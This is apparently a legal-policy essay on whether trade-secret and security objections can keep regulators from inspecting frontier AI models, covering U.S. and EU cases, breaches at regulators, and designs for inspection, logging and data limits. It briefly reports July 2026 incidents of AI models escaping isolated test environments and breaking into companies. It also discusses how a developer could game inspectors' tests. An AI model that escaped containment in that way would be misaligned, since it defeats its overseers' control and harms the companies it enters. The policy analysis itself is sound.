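The weights of a closed model easily qualify as a trade secret because they are very valuable and the developer guards them, but weights that anyone can download do not. Training data is a mixed case because public web pages are not secret, though a company's selection of them may be.

The trade secret claim is weakest for material that would show whether a firm followed its own safety rules. A competitor can't build a better model by reading a message in which an engineer asks for a delay and her manager refuses. The message may be confidential and embarrassing, but trade secret law wasn't written to protect firms from embarrassment.

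Firms also tend to claim trade secret protection for too much. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price rises to the state and lets them mark parts of their reports as trade secrets. By May 2020, companies had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). An annual report by the state agency, which the industry cited in court, put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. Some of these claims are surely valid, but with more than four per report, officials can hardly examine each one, and a company can add another with almost no effort.

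### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading American case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Congress then let the agency use one company's data when judging a competitor's application, and disclose some of the data to the public. Monsanto sued under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it.

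The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended mostly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which varied because the law had changed twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Could later disclosure, or use for a competitor, be a taking? |
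|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No express promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection, with the limits set out in the statute | No |

Even for the middle period, the Court would not block the statute, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. Musser adds that the Court accepted a requirement that companies arbitrate the value of their data before going to court.

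Monsanto gave the EPA its data to get its registrations and objected to what the agency did with the data afterward. It did not win a right to keep the agency from reading the data. The case therefore does little for an AI developer that wants to keep inspectors out altogether, but it considerably helps one that fears an agency will pass its methods to a competitor, provided that the government promised secrecy.

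Musser suggests that legislators can reduce the risk of takings claims by not promising secrecy, though some scholars think a government can't make a company give up property rights as a condition of getting a licence. Refusing to promise secrecy may be sensible for a law whose purpose is publication, but it seems unwise for an inspection law, because officials might never use their freedom to publish, and every developer would have a reason to tell them as little as possible.

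Developers can also argue that *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakened *Monsanto*. In *Monsanto*, the Court treated the submission of data as a fair exchange for the benefit of a registration. In *Horne*, it held that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can require raisin farmers to hand over part of their crop. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* by noting that "raisins are not dangerous pesticides."

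A model that might help someone make a pathogen is closer to the pesticide. But the United States does not currently require a general licence to release such a model, so a developer can argue that it has received nothing in exchange for its secrets. That argument would be much weaker under the MONITOR Act, which would make release depend on government approval.

### Publication: cigarettes and drug prices

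The best-known case about publishing trade secrets is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law. The law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, and allowed officials to publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. Musser describes the ruling as the only one to invalidate a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

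The two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely and is therefore automatically, or "per se", a taking. The other thought that this rule applied only to land and used the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs how much value the owner loses, whether the law upsets reasonable expectations behind an investment, and the character of what the government did. That judge found that the Massachusetts law was a taking under this test too.

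Oregon has done better in court so far. Its drug price law lets officials publish a trade secret when the public interest requires it. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit applied the *Penn Central* test and rejected the industry's claim that any use of this power would be a taking. Officials had never used the power at the time of the ruling.

The trade association PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, which it says prevents drug manufacturers from ever bringing a takings claim. Oregon (2026) replies that a possible future disclosure doesn't make the law invalid on its face. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its opinion. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that they do this in only about a dozen cases a term.

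One question in the petition, as listed in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. If they do, an AI developer will argue that its industry is barely regulated, and it could end up with stronger rights than a drug company simply because Congress has been slow to regulate AI.

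*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that AI companies could not reasonably assume that no disclosure law would follow, because they developed their methods while the rules were still unsettled. This is persuasive for anything a developer creates from now on, but less so for work from 2022, when few companies would have expected such a law.

### xAI against California

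California's AB 2013 tests the trade secret objection on AI itself. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law covers models released since 2022 and has no exemption for trade secrets. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, points out on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it does not require anyone to publish weights or source code.

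Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It said in its complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day, xAI published a short summary of its datasets, which it said gave away no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs without suing.

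xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains the company's best case. Developers spend heavily to find good data that their rivals don't use. Consumers mostly want to know how well a model performs, and will learn little about that from a list of datasets. Competitors have the skill and the motive to use the list, so they gain the most from it. The motion calls the law both a per se taking and a taking under the *Penn Central* test. The per se claim is ambitious: Hattingh knows of no company that has won on it, and in *Philip Morris* it persuaded only one of the two judges in the majority.

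Federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. The company had described what "many AI companies" do, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

It is hard to describe a secret in a public lawsuit without giving it away, but courts regularly accept such evidence under seal, so xAI could have said more about its secrets than it did. The law's vague demands also hurt xAI's case. In Hattingh's example, a company with a clever new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

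xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and the case before Judge Bernal is on hold.

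Winning on the trade secret claim would not help xAI much against an inspector. The company's main complaint is that competitors would read its summaries, and an official with a duty of secrecy is not a competitor. Hattingh suggests, as a point in xAI's favour, that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest without publication. If the courts strike down AB 2013 for revealing secrets to everyone, states that still want the information could require confidential inspection instead.

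### How well American agencies keep secrets

A trade secret normally keeps its legal status when it is shared with someone who has a duty to protect it. Otherwise, AI companies would lose their trade secrets whenever they shared them with a contractor. OpenAI is letting Transluce's staff read its models' raw reasoning under a contract, so it would struggle to argue that all outside access destroys secrecy. Its best reply is that it chose those outsiders and can stop giving them access, and that government offices leak information.

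Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but for decades many courts also required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for individual stores' food stamp revenue. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most of what an AI developer holds would easily meet that test. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary, so a careful developer will ask for one in writing.

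The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets permits an agency to withhold a document but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a trade secret without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine and the loss of the official's job. Prosecutions are rare, and a company can't sue under the Act, although it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its documents.

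The Act generally doesn't cover the staff of private contractors, so it would do little about a leak from an independent verification organisation, though the organisation would still have to obey ordinary trade secret law. The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write rules for handling sensitive material and protecting trade secrets in these organisations' reports. It would be simple to add a criminal ban on leaks by their staff.

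Agencies can also share documents lawfully. Material that the FTC obtains by compulsion in an investigation, such as the files it demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, is exempt from freedom of information requests. But the FTC can share it with other law enforcement agencies, including state agencies, if they promise to keep it confidential. It can't withhold the material from Congress, whose members have constitutional immunity for what they reveal in a debate, so even a developer that trusts the FTC's lawyers might worry that a hostile senator would disclose its secrets.

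Agencies can also disclose trade secrets by accident. Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals alleged that the Food and Drug Administration had posted its secrets about making a thyroid drug on the agency's public website. In 2005 an appeals court let the company sue the government for damages, though damages can't make the information secret again.

### What EU law promises

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

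Trade secret protection does not let a developer refuse an inspection. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 leaves intact any law that requires companies to reveal secrets to public authorities in the public interest. A firm can still argue that officials don't strictly need particular material, and this is worth doing when they ask for a whole codebase to answer a question about one safety filter.

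Officials also have a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, even after they leave their jobs. The European Commission's July regulation extends this duty to the outside experts who test models, and lets the Commission dismiss an expert who fails to protect what they have seen.

The Commission can also be liable for damages if it reveals confidential information. Stanley Adams had reported his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, for breaking competition law, and the Commission passed on documents that helped the company identify him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses.

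#### Who may read the file

The Commission faces a harder problem if it opens proceedings to fine a developer, because the developer has a right to see the evidence, and some of that evidence may be another firm's secret. For example, the Commission might accuse Norhaven, the invented firm, of having weaker safeguards than a competitor, and rely on the competitor's confidential test results.

Under Article 8 of the regulation, Norhaven receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom Norhaven must name in advance, can read the full file. They can't show it to Norhaven or use it for anything but the case and related proceedings. The Commission can require them to read it at its offices, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them. The right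 of access doesn't cover the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

If one of these advisers takes a job with Norhaven or another company in the same market during the investigation or in the three years after it, the adviser and Norhaven must inform the Commission. The adviser must also give an assurance that he no longer has access to the secret documents. The regulation places no matching duty on the experts who test a model, although they may well learn more than a lawyer does from reading the file.

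This arrangement protects the competitor but puts Norhaven at some disadvantage. Norhaven's own engineers are the people most likely to notice a flaw in the competitor's tests, but they can't see the tests. Outside experts can do much of the review, but very few people understand frontier evaluations, and many of those who do have ties to a developer. Once the advisers get access, they have one week to request a version they can show their client. The Commission should be generous with such requests when a fine depends on technical results.

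Under Article 9, the Commission can also require the owner of a secret to mark what is confidential, justify each claim document by document, and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the owner doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. This is a sensible response to the kind of mass secrecy claims made in Oregon.

If the Commission rejects a claim, the owner has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives the owner a chance to go to court. In 1986 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision in a case where officials had given a competitor documents from the chemical company AKZO before AKZO could challenge the disclosure. A large developer's lawyers can act within two weeks, though the time is short.

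The regulation does less to help a developer prove that an expert copied its secrets. The Commission can tell a developer to switch off logging during an evaluation, so a developer that suspects copying might have no record to show a court. The Commission has a good reason for the rule, because a developer that watches the tests can prepare for the next ones. The Commission could meet both concerns by keeping its own log and giving it to a judge if a dispute arises.

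### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements appear to contain the bar on government access that developers want. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada in force since 2020, prohibits a government from demanding the source code of another member's company, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a similar rule in Article 14.17. Governments wrote these clauses largely to stop countries from making foreign companies hand over their technology in return for market access.

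The USMCA has a broad exception that lets regulators require a company to make its code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that disclosing code to regulators in this way should not harm its status as a trade secret.

The word "specific" could be hard to apply. An order for the code behind a particular incident clearly qualifies, but a rule that every foreign developer must deposit its code before each release probably doesn't. Standing supervision might qualify, depending on whether a routine visit counts as a specific inspection.

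The CPTPP has no such exception for regulators. Its ban covers only mass-market software, which would include a popular chatbot but not a system built for one customer, and it excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A government could rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life, or on its security exception, which covers whatever the government itself considers necessary for its essential security. It could also argue that a demand made during an investigation is not a condition of sale. Each of these arguments is plausible, but a regulator could rely more safely on an explicit exception like the USMCA's.

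Even so, the clauses would do little to stop AI inspection. Weights are not code that anyone wrote, so an order for them probably falls outside both agreements. An order to open an API probably does too. A developer also can't enforce the clauses itself and would have to persuade its government to bring a dispute. And the EU belongs to neither agreement, so an American company can't use the clauses against the AI Act.

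The United States has itself become less sure about such clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for a source code rule in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home. Negotiators drafted the clauses before most governments had thought about inspecting AI models, and future clauses could state that they do not limit safety testing.

### Limits on use, or a bar on access

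The law therefore gives developers a good argument for limiting what officials do with their secrets, but a poor one for keeping officials from seeing them. *Monsanto* would support a claim for compensation if an agency promised secrecy and then gave one developer's training method to another. In the EU, the same disclosure would breach Article 78. Neither prevents the agency from reading about the method to check whether it is safe.

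Copying deserves stricter limits than reading, because a copy can be used for purposes unrelated to inspection. Suppose the Energy Department obtained a model's weights for testing, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow, and its laboratories then used the model for their own research. The government would be getting for free a product that the developer sells, and the developer would have a strong claim for payment. The bill could avoid this problem by limiting any copy to testing and requiring its deletion by a set date.

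Requiring officials to try less intrusive methods first is reasonable for some secrets. The AI Act already does this for the source code of high-risk systems, and American trading firms made much the same argument when they fought a regulator's plan to see their source code. Such a rule delays access but does not forbid it. It should not apply to incident records or internal warnings, because there is often no good substitute for them.

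It is harder to regulate how officials use what they remember. Suppose an inspector sees that one company has an excellent way to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, then visits a competitor whose method is poor. Explaining the better method would give away a trade secret, but saying nothing would leave the competitor selling a more dangerous model. She could tell the competitor what result it must achieve but not how, as the law probably requires, and the competitor may then take a year to work out the rest. To spread the method sooner, the government could pay the first company for it, much as the EPA's system made later applicants pay for Monsanto's data.

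## The security objection

The security objection to inspection is about harm to the public. If criminals steal a model that can write attack code, the people they attack may have no connection to the developer. When an agency instead leaks a training method to a competitor, the developer loses money, which compensation can at least partly make up for.

The security objection and the trade-secret objection often cover different material. A clever way of cleaning training data is a trade secret, but few criminals would have a use for it. A list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards would be very useful to an attacker but would do little for a competitor.

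The argument runs:

1. Every copy of a model's weights, and every account that can reach them, gives thieves another way in.
2. Regulators often defend their systems less well than developers do.
3. Nobody can recall weights after a thief has copied them.
4. So governments should not make developers give officials copies or accounts.

BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made much of this argument to the European Commission (BSA, 2026). It added that regulators increasingly expect developers to keep strict control of their weights, and that an order to share them contradicts that expectation. It also warned that governments with weaker security or hostile interests would copy the demand.

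The first premise is true, but the added risk varies a lot. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a 2024 report by the think tank RAND that counted 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of letting private evaluators in, including stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends. That project, which Google supported, did not cover regulators, but an official's password can be stolen as easily as an evaluator's. Still, a few extra accounts at a company with thousands of staff add much less risk than a full copy of the weights on a government server, where the developer can't see what happens to it.

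The third premise is also true of closed models. A developer can suspend a customer who misuses its API, but a thief with the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it unobserved. The objection does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

### Breaches of regulators

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises many of the largest American banks. SIFMA (2025), a trade association for the securities industry, and three other financial groups told the Treasury secretary that hackers probably had access to about 148,000 of the OCC's emails from around May 2023. The agency discovered the breach in February 2025, after Microsoft noticed unusual activity. The OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

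Banks also regularly sent the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Two months after discovering the hack, the agency had not told them whether the hackers had obtained any of these assessments. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citigroup, which had more reason to cooperate because it was under a consent order, reportedly kept doing so. A former OCC lawyer called the banks' response a sign of "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". That seems too strong, because examiners working inside the banks kept their access. But a regulator that fails to protect banks' information will get less cooperation and may then miss real problems.

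The hack of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2016 did more measurable damage. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker got into EDGAR, the system that companies use to file their reports, and took unpublished earnings results. Traders traded on them before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The results were in test files, which companies could submit to check that EDGAR would accept the real ones. Some companies had put their actual figures in the test files, although made-up numbers would have worked as well.

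Security at American financial regulators has not obviously improved since. Orrick's *OIG reports declining cybersecurity maturity ratings at the Fed and the CFPB* (2026) describes an inspector general's finding that the security programmes of the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were "no longer effective". The finding about the Federal Reserve was based partly on how it protected confidential information about the banks it supervises.

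The European Commission, which can now demand access to weights, suffered a breach in March 2026. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that an attacker used a tampered version of a security tool called Trivy to steal a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The attacker took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which a criminal group then published. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) notes that another incident months earlier may have exposed some staff details.

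This breach is weaker evidence than it looks. The account ran public websites, and the Commission would presumably not store a frontier model there. Investigators found no sign that the attacker had reached other accounts. The Commission received its first alerts five days after the key was stolen, whereas the OCC's hackers went unnoticed for about 21 months.

None of these agencies was guarding anything like a frontier model, and other parts of government have better security. The US Energy Department, which would receive weights under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, already protects nuclear weapons secrets. But even the best agencies sometimes fail to keep their secrets safe. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and within a month attackers had used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

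### The developers' own record

RAND's report also defined five security levels. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders but not attackers with greater resources. In a talk called *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart placed most of these companies between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because companies do not publish their levels.

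The companies' own policies were not much more ambitious. In 2025 Anthropic described its weights as highly protected against most attackers, but did not promise to protect them from the most capable states. Google DeepMind's framework only recommended security levels for its future models.

In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the breach as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers reached private code during security testing. Private code is not the same as model weights, but a hostile state could assign more than three people to such an attack.

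The escapes of July 2026 also count against the developers. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on it days before OpenAI revealed its role. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its own cases in a review after OpenAI's disclosure. These incidents involved models escaping rather than outsiders stealing them. But developers also offer inspectors isolated test environments instead of a copy of the model, so inspectors have reason to ask how well those environments work.

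A frontier developer probably protects its weights better than a bank regulator protects its email, but the developers' argument doesn't depend on this, because a second copy adds risk even if the regulator is equally secure. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from Norhaven, the invented firm. If an equally secure regulator holds a second copy, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or nearly 4%. If the regulator's risk is 5%, the combined chance is about 7%.

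The regulator's copy of a model adds most to the risk of theft by criminals. If Norhaven can keep a gang out and the regulator cannot, the regulator's copy creates most of the danger. A state that can already break into Norhaven gains much less from a second target. Either way, the added risk is a reason to avoid unnecessary copies, and officials can often inspect a model without taking one.

### Inspecting without a copy

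Bank regulators have already moved to limit the sensitive material examiners take away. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank can tell examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive, such as detailed results of attempts to break into its systems. Examiners then consider reading them at the bank, viewing them on the bank's own systems, or accepting a summary or redacted version. They can still take a document if they need it for the record and their superiors approve. The agencies also promised to notify banks of a material breach within 72 hours of establishing which banks it affects.

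That is a sensible compromise, but the industry has asked for more. SIFMA and the other groups wanted firms to be able to redact open vulnerabilities and details of weak controls, which a security examiner needs to see. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only*, a summary of a 2026 paper by nine associations, recommends giving examiners samples instead of complete sets of documents. This is reasonable if the examiner picks the sample, but a firm that picks its own can leave out the worst cases.

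An AI inspector has four main ways to work without taking the model away:

| Method | What it protects | What the inspector may be unable to learn |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised room at the firm | Files stay on the firm's computers, and staff know who opened them | Anything that needs weeks of work, the inspector's own tools or another firm's files |
| A remote session on the firm's machines | The weights stay with the firm, which can end the session | Whether the machine holds the same model that customers or staff use |
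| A secure computing environment | The inspector can't copy the weights, and the firm can't read the tests | Anything outside the analyses that both sides approved in advance |
| Tests sent to the model | The weights and internal workings stay hidden | How the model reaches its answers, and which abilities its refusals hide |

Supervised rooms protect weights very well, since nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. They protect ideas less well, because an inspector who reads about an idea can remember it. In a report on protecting the algorithmic insights behind AI models, RAND considers such insights harder to protect than weights because they are so widely distributed. Supervised rooms suit documents and source code best. Britain, for example, used a special laboratory to examine code from the Chinese telecom company Huawei.

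Remote sessions suit longer tests, but anyone who steals the inspector's password can see whatever the inspector can. The firm can reduce the risk by allowing only approved laptops and closing every account on a fixed date. Inspectors can check that they have the right model by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. If even one weight differs, the hash will almost certainly differ. But a dishonest firm could fake the result, because it controls the machine.

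A secure computing environment addresses this with special processors that encrypt data while they work on it, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The firm supplies its weights and the inspector supplies the tests, both encrypted. The processor signs a record of the software it has loaded, and each side releases its key only if that record matches the program they agreed on. The program then runs the tests and outputs only the results.

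This would be close to ideal if it worked perfectly. But both sides have to trust the chip maker, researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors, and a frontier model has to run across many of them at once. Good testers also improvise, which is difficult if they need the firm's approval for each new program.

The simplest method is to send tests to the model. Inspectors can send them through the API or give them to the firm to run. A firm that runs the tests itself learns all the questions and could rerun the tests until the results look good, so officials should at least watch.

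BSA argued that controlled API access, joint testing or secure environments can fully achieve the AI Office's aims, and asked the Commission to delete outsiders' access to weights from its regulation. This claim goes too far, because API access alone would miss abilities that a model's refusals hide. However, the final regulation allows "access to model weights" and does not mention handing over a copy, so the Commission could retrain and probe Norhaven's model on Norhaven's own machines. BSA also feared that officials might alter a model while customers were using it, but officials could avoid this by working on a separate copy inside the firm.

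The European Commission's rules on its experts' security are rather loose. CCIA Europe wanted strict, verified requirements, but the Commission has to assess only whether an expert has security protocols "or has access to" them. Experts must also follow the AI Act's rules on protecting and deleting data. The regulation sets no minimum standard comparable to RAND's levels, though this matters less if experts never take the weights away.

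### The dispute over logs

When an inspector works on a firm's machines, the firm can normally record everything the inspector does. Article 2(3) of the Commission's regulation lets it require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The March draft let the Commission require logs to be "disabled and removed", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text drops the power to have them removed.

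Uuk supports the rule because providers could otherwise adapt their models to the tests. Norhaven, for example, could block the experts' prompts overnight without fixing the underlying fault.

CCIA Europe replies that the AI Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and that logs are essential to it. Switching off logging might also breach duties that data protection or financial regulators enforce. BSA adds that without logs a firm can't verify that officials used their access only for the evaluation.

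The Commission's own experience supports the firms. In March its security staff detected the theft from its cloud account through alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's APIs and an abnormal rise in network traffic. If Norhaven had to switch off all such monitoring, a thief with an expert's stolen password could take the weights undetected, and neither side could later prove who had done it.

A log that the Commission keeps for a judge to read later would be too slow to stop a theft. Norhaven needs an alarm while the thief is still connected. It does not need to read the prompts, however, and a good arrangement would separate the two:

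- Norhaven records who logs in, from which machine, when, and how much data leaves.
- The system encrypts the prompts, answers and test programs before storing them. The Commission and an independent custodian each hold half of the key, so neither can read the record alone.
- Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who deletes or changes an entry breaks the chain.
- Norhaven can cut the connection if it suspects theft, but must explain why within a day, and the Commission gets the lost time back.

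A hard limit on outgoing data would help even more. Suppose the experts send 50,000 prompts a day and each answer takes up 4,000 bytes, or roughly 700 words. The answers would total 200 megabytes a day. At that limit, a thief would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to take two terabytes of weights. Tests of a model's internal workings produce far more data, so the experts would have to analyse that data on Norhaven's machines and take away only the results.

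Norhaven might still treat the Commission's traffic differently from everyone else's, because it would know which accounts belonged to the experts. Officials could check by buying ordinary subscriptions without identifying themselves and sending some of the same prompts. If the experts' accounts got far more refusals than the ordinary ones, Norhaven would have to explain the difference.

Limits on outgoing data can't keep the model's weaknesses secret, because a prompt that defeats its safeguards may fit in a text message. The experts' findings would be worth stealing, much like the banks' vulnerability assessments at the OCC. The Commission should keep these findings on computers with no internet connection and tell Norhaven about any dangerous weaknesses as soon as the relevant tests are finished, so that Norhaven can fix them.

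The regulation allows such an arrangement, since the Commission "may" switch off logging but does not have to. Norhaven should propose it during the structured dialogue, before the Commission issues its decision. If the Commission ordered all logging off anyway, Norhaven would have a good argument in court that the order went further than necessary.

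## Reach over foreign firms and unreleased models

A secure room or a separate log may satisfy a developer that worries about how officials inspect its model, but not one that denies their right to inspect it. A foreign developer may claim that the law does not cover the company, that it does not cover the particular model, or that nobody can make the company obey. These claims are easy to confuse, but the last is about enforcement, so a firm that loses on the first two can still refuse to hand over anything.

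### Whether the law covers the firm

Under Article 2 of the AI Act, the rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free of charge. OpenAI would fall under the Act even without an office, employee or server in Europe, because it supplies its models to Europeans.

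Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* advises foreign providers that the Act covers them if their model is accessible in the EU. This rule is safe for a cautious company but slightly too broad. A developer that blocks European customers has probably not supplied the EU market just because a user there gets around the block.

Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. Officials can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching its duties under the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

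An authorised representative gives officials an address in Europe and a set of documents, but not the model's weights. Officials can also expect to collect little money through the representative, because Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines only against the provider. A company that denies the Act applies to it is unlikely to appoint a representative at all.

#### DeepSeek, Clearview and 4chan

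Three disputes under older laws show how firms make the argument.

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores, but Italians had already downloaded it, which made its claim that it did not operate there hard to believe. DeepSeek was later more accommodating with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers.

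Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. In 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data, although it had no office in Britain and by then no British customers. A tribunal overturned the penalty in 2023 because Clearview worked only for foreign law enforcement and security agencies, and the tribunal considered those agencies' activities outside the scope of the law.

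The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that data protection law reaches a foreign company whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, even if the company's customers do the monitoring. It also held that a private company can't claim the immunity of the foreign governments it serves. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. The ruling is an imperfect guide to the reach of the AI Act, because the Act's rules on models depend on supply to the EU market, and a developer can more easily avoid supplying a market than avoid collecting data about the people who live there.

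Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, demanded that the American message board 4chan provide its assessment of the risks from illegal content and its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not answer. In August 2025 it and the operator of another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They want the court to declare that Ofcom's demands have no force in the United States and violate their constitutional rights. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom argues that, as a foreign public body, it is immune from suit in American courts. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits.

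Firms in 4chan's position have a serious complaint. If every country can regulate any website its residents can read, a small site is subject to nearly 200 sets of rules, most of which its operators have never heard of. The complaint is much weaker coming from a frontier developer that sells subscriptions in euros and has a sales team in Dublin.

### Whether the law covers the model

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that OpenAI's own report gives an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. OpenAI falls under the Act as a company, but by the autumn lawyers were arguing about whether the Act covers that model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the Commission's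 inquiry raises the same doubt about models that escape from tests.

#### The case for exclusion

1. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on "providers", and a provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market.
2. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU.
3. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
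4. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.
5. A model that escapes during a test, or that only its developer uses, has not reached the market.
6. So the Act's duties do not apply to it, and the Commission has no compliance to check.

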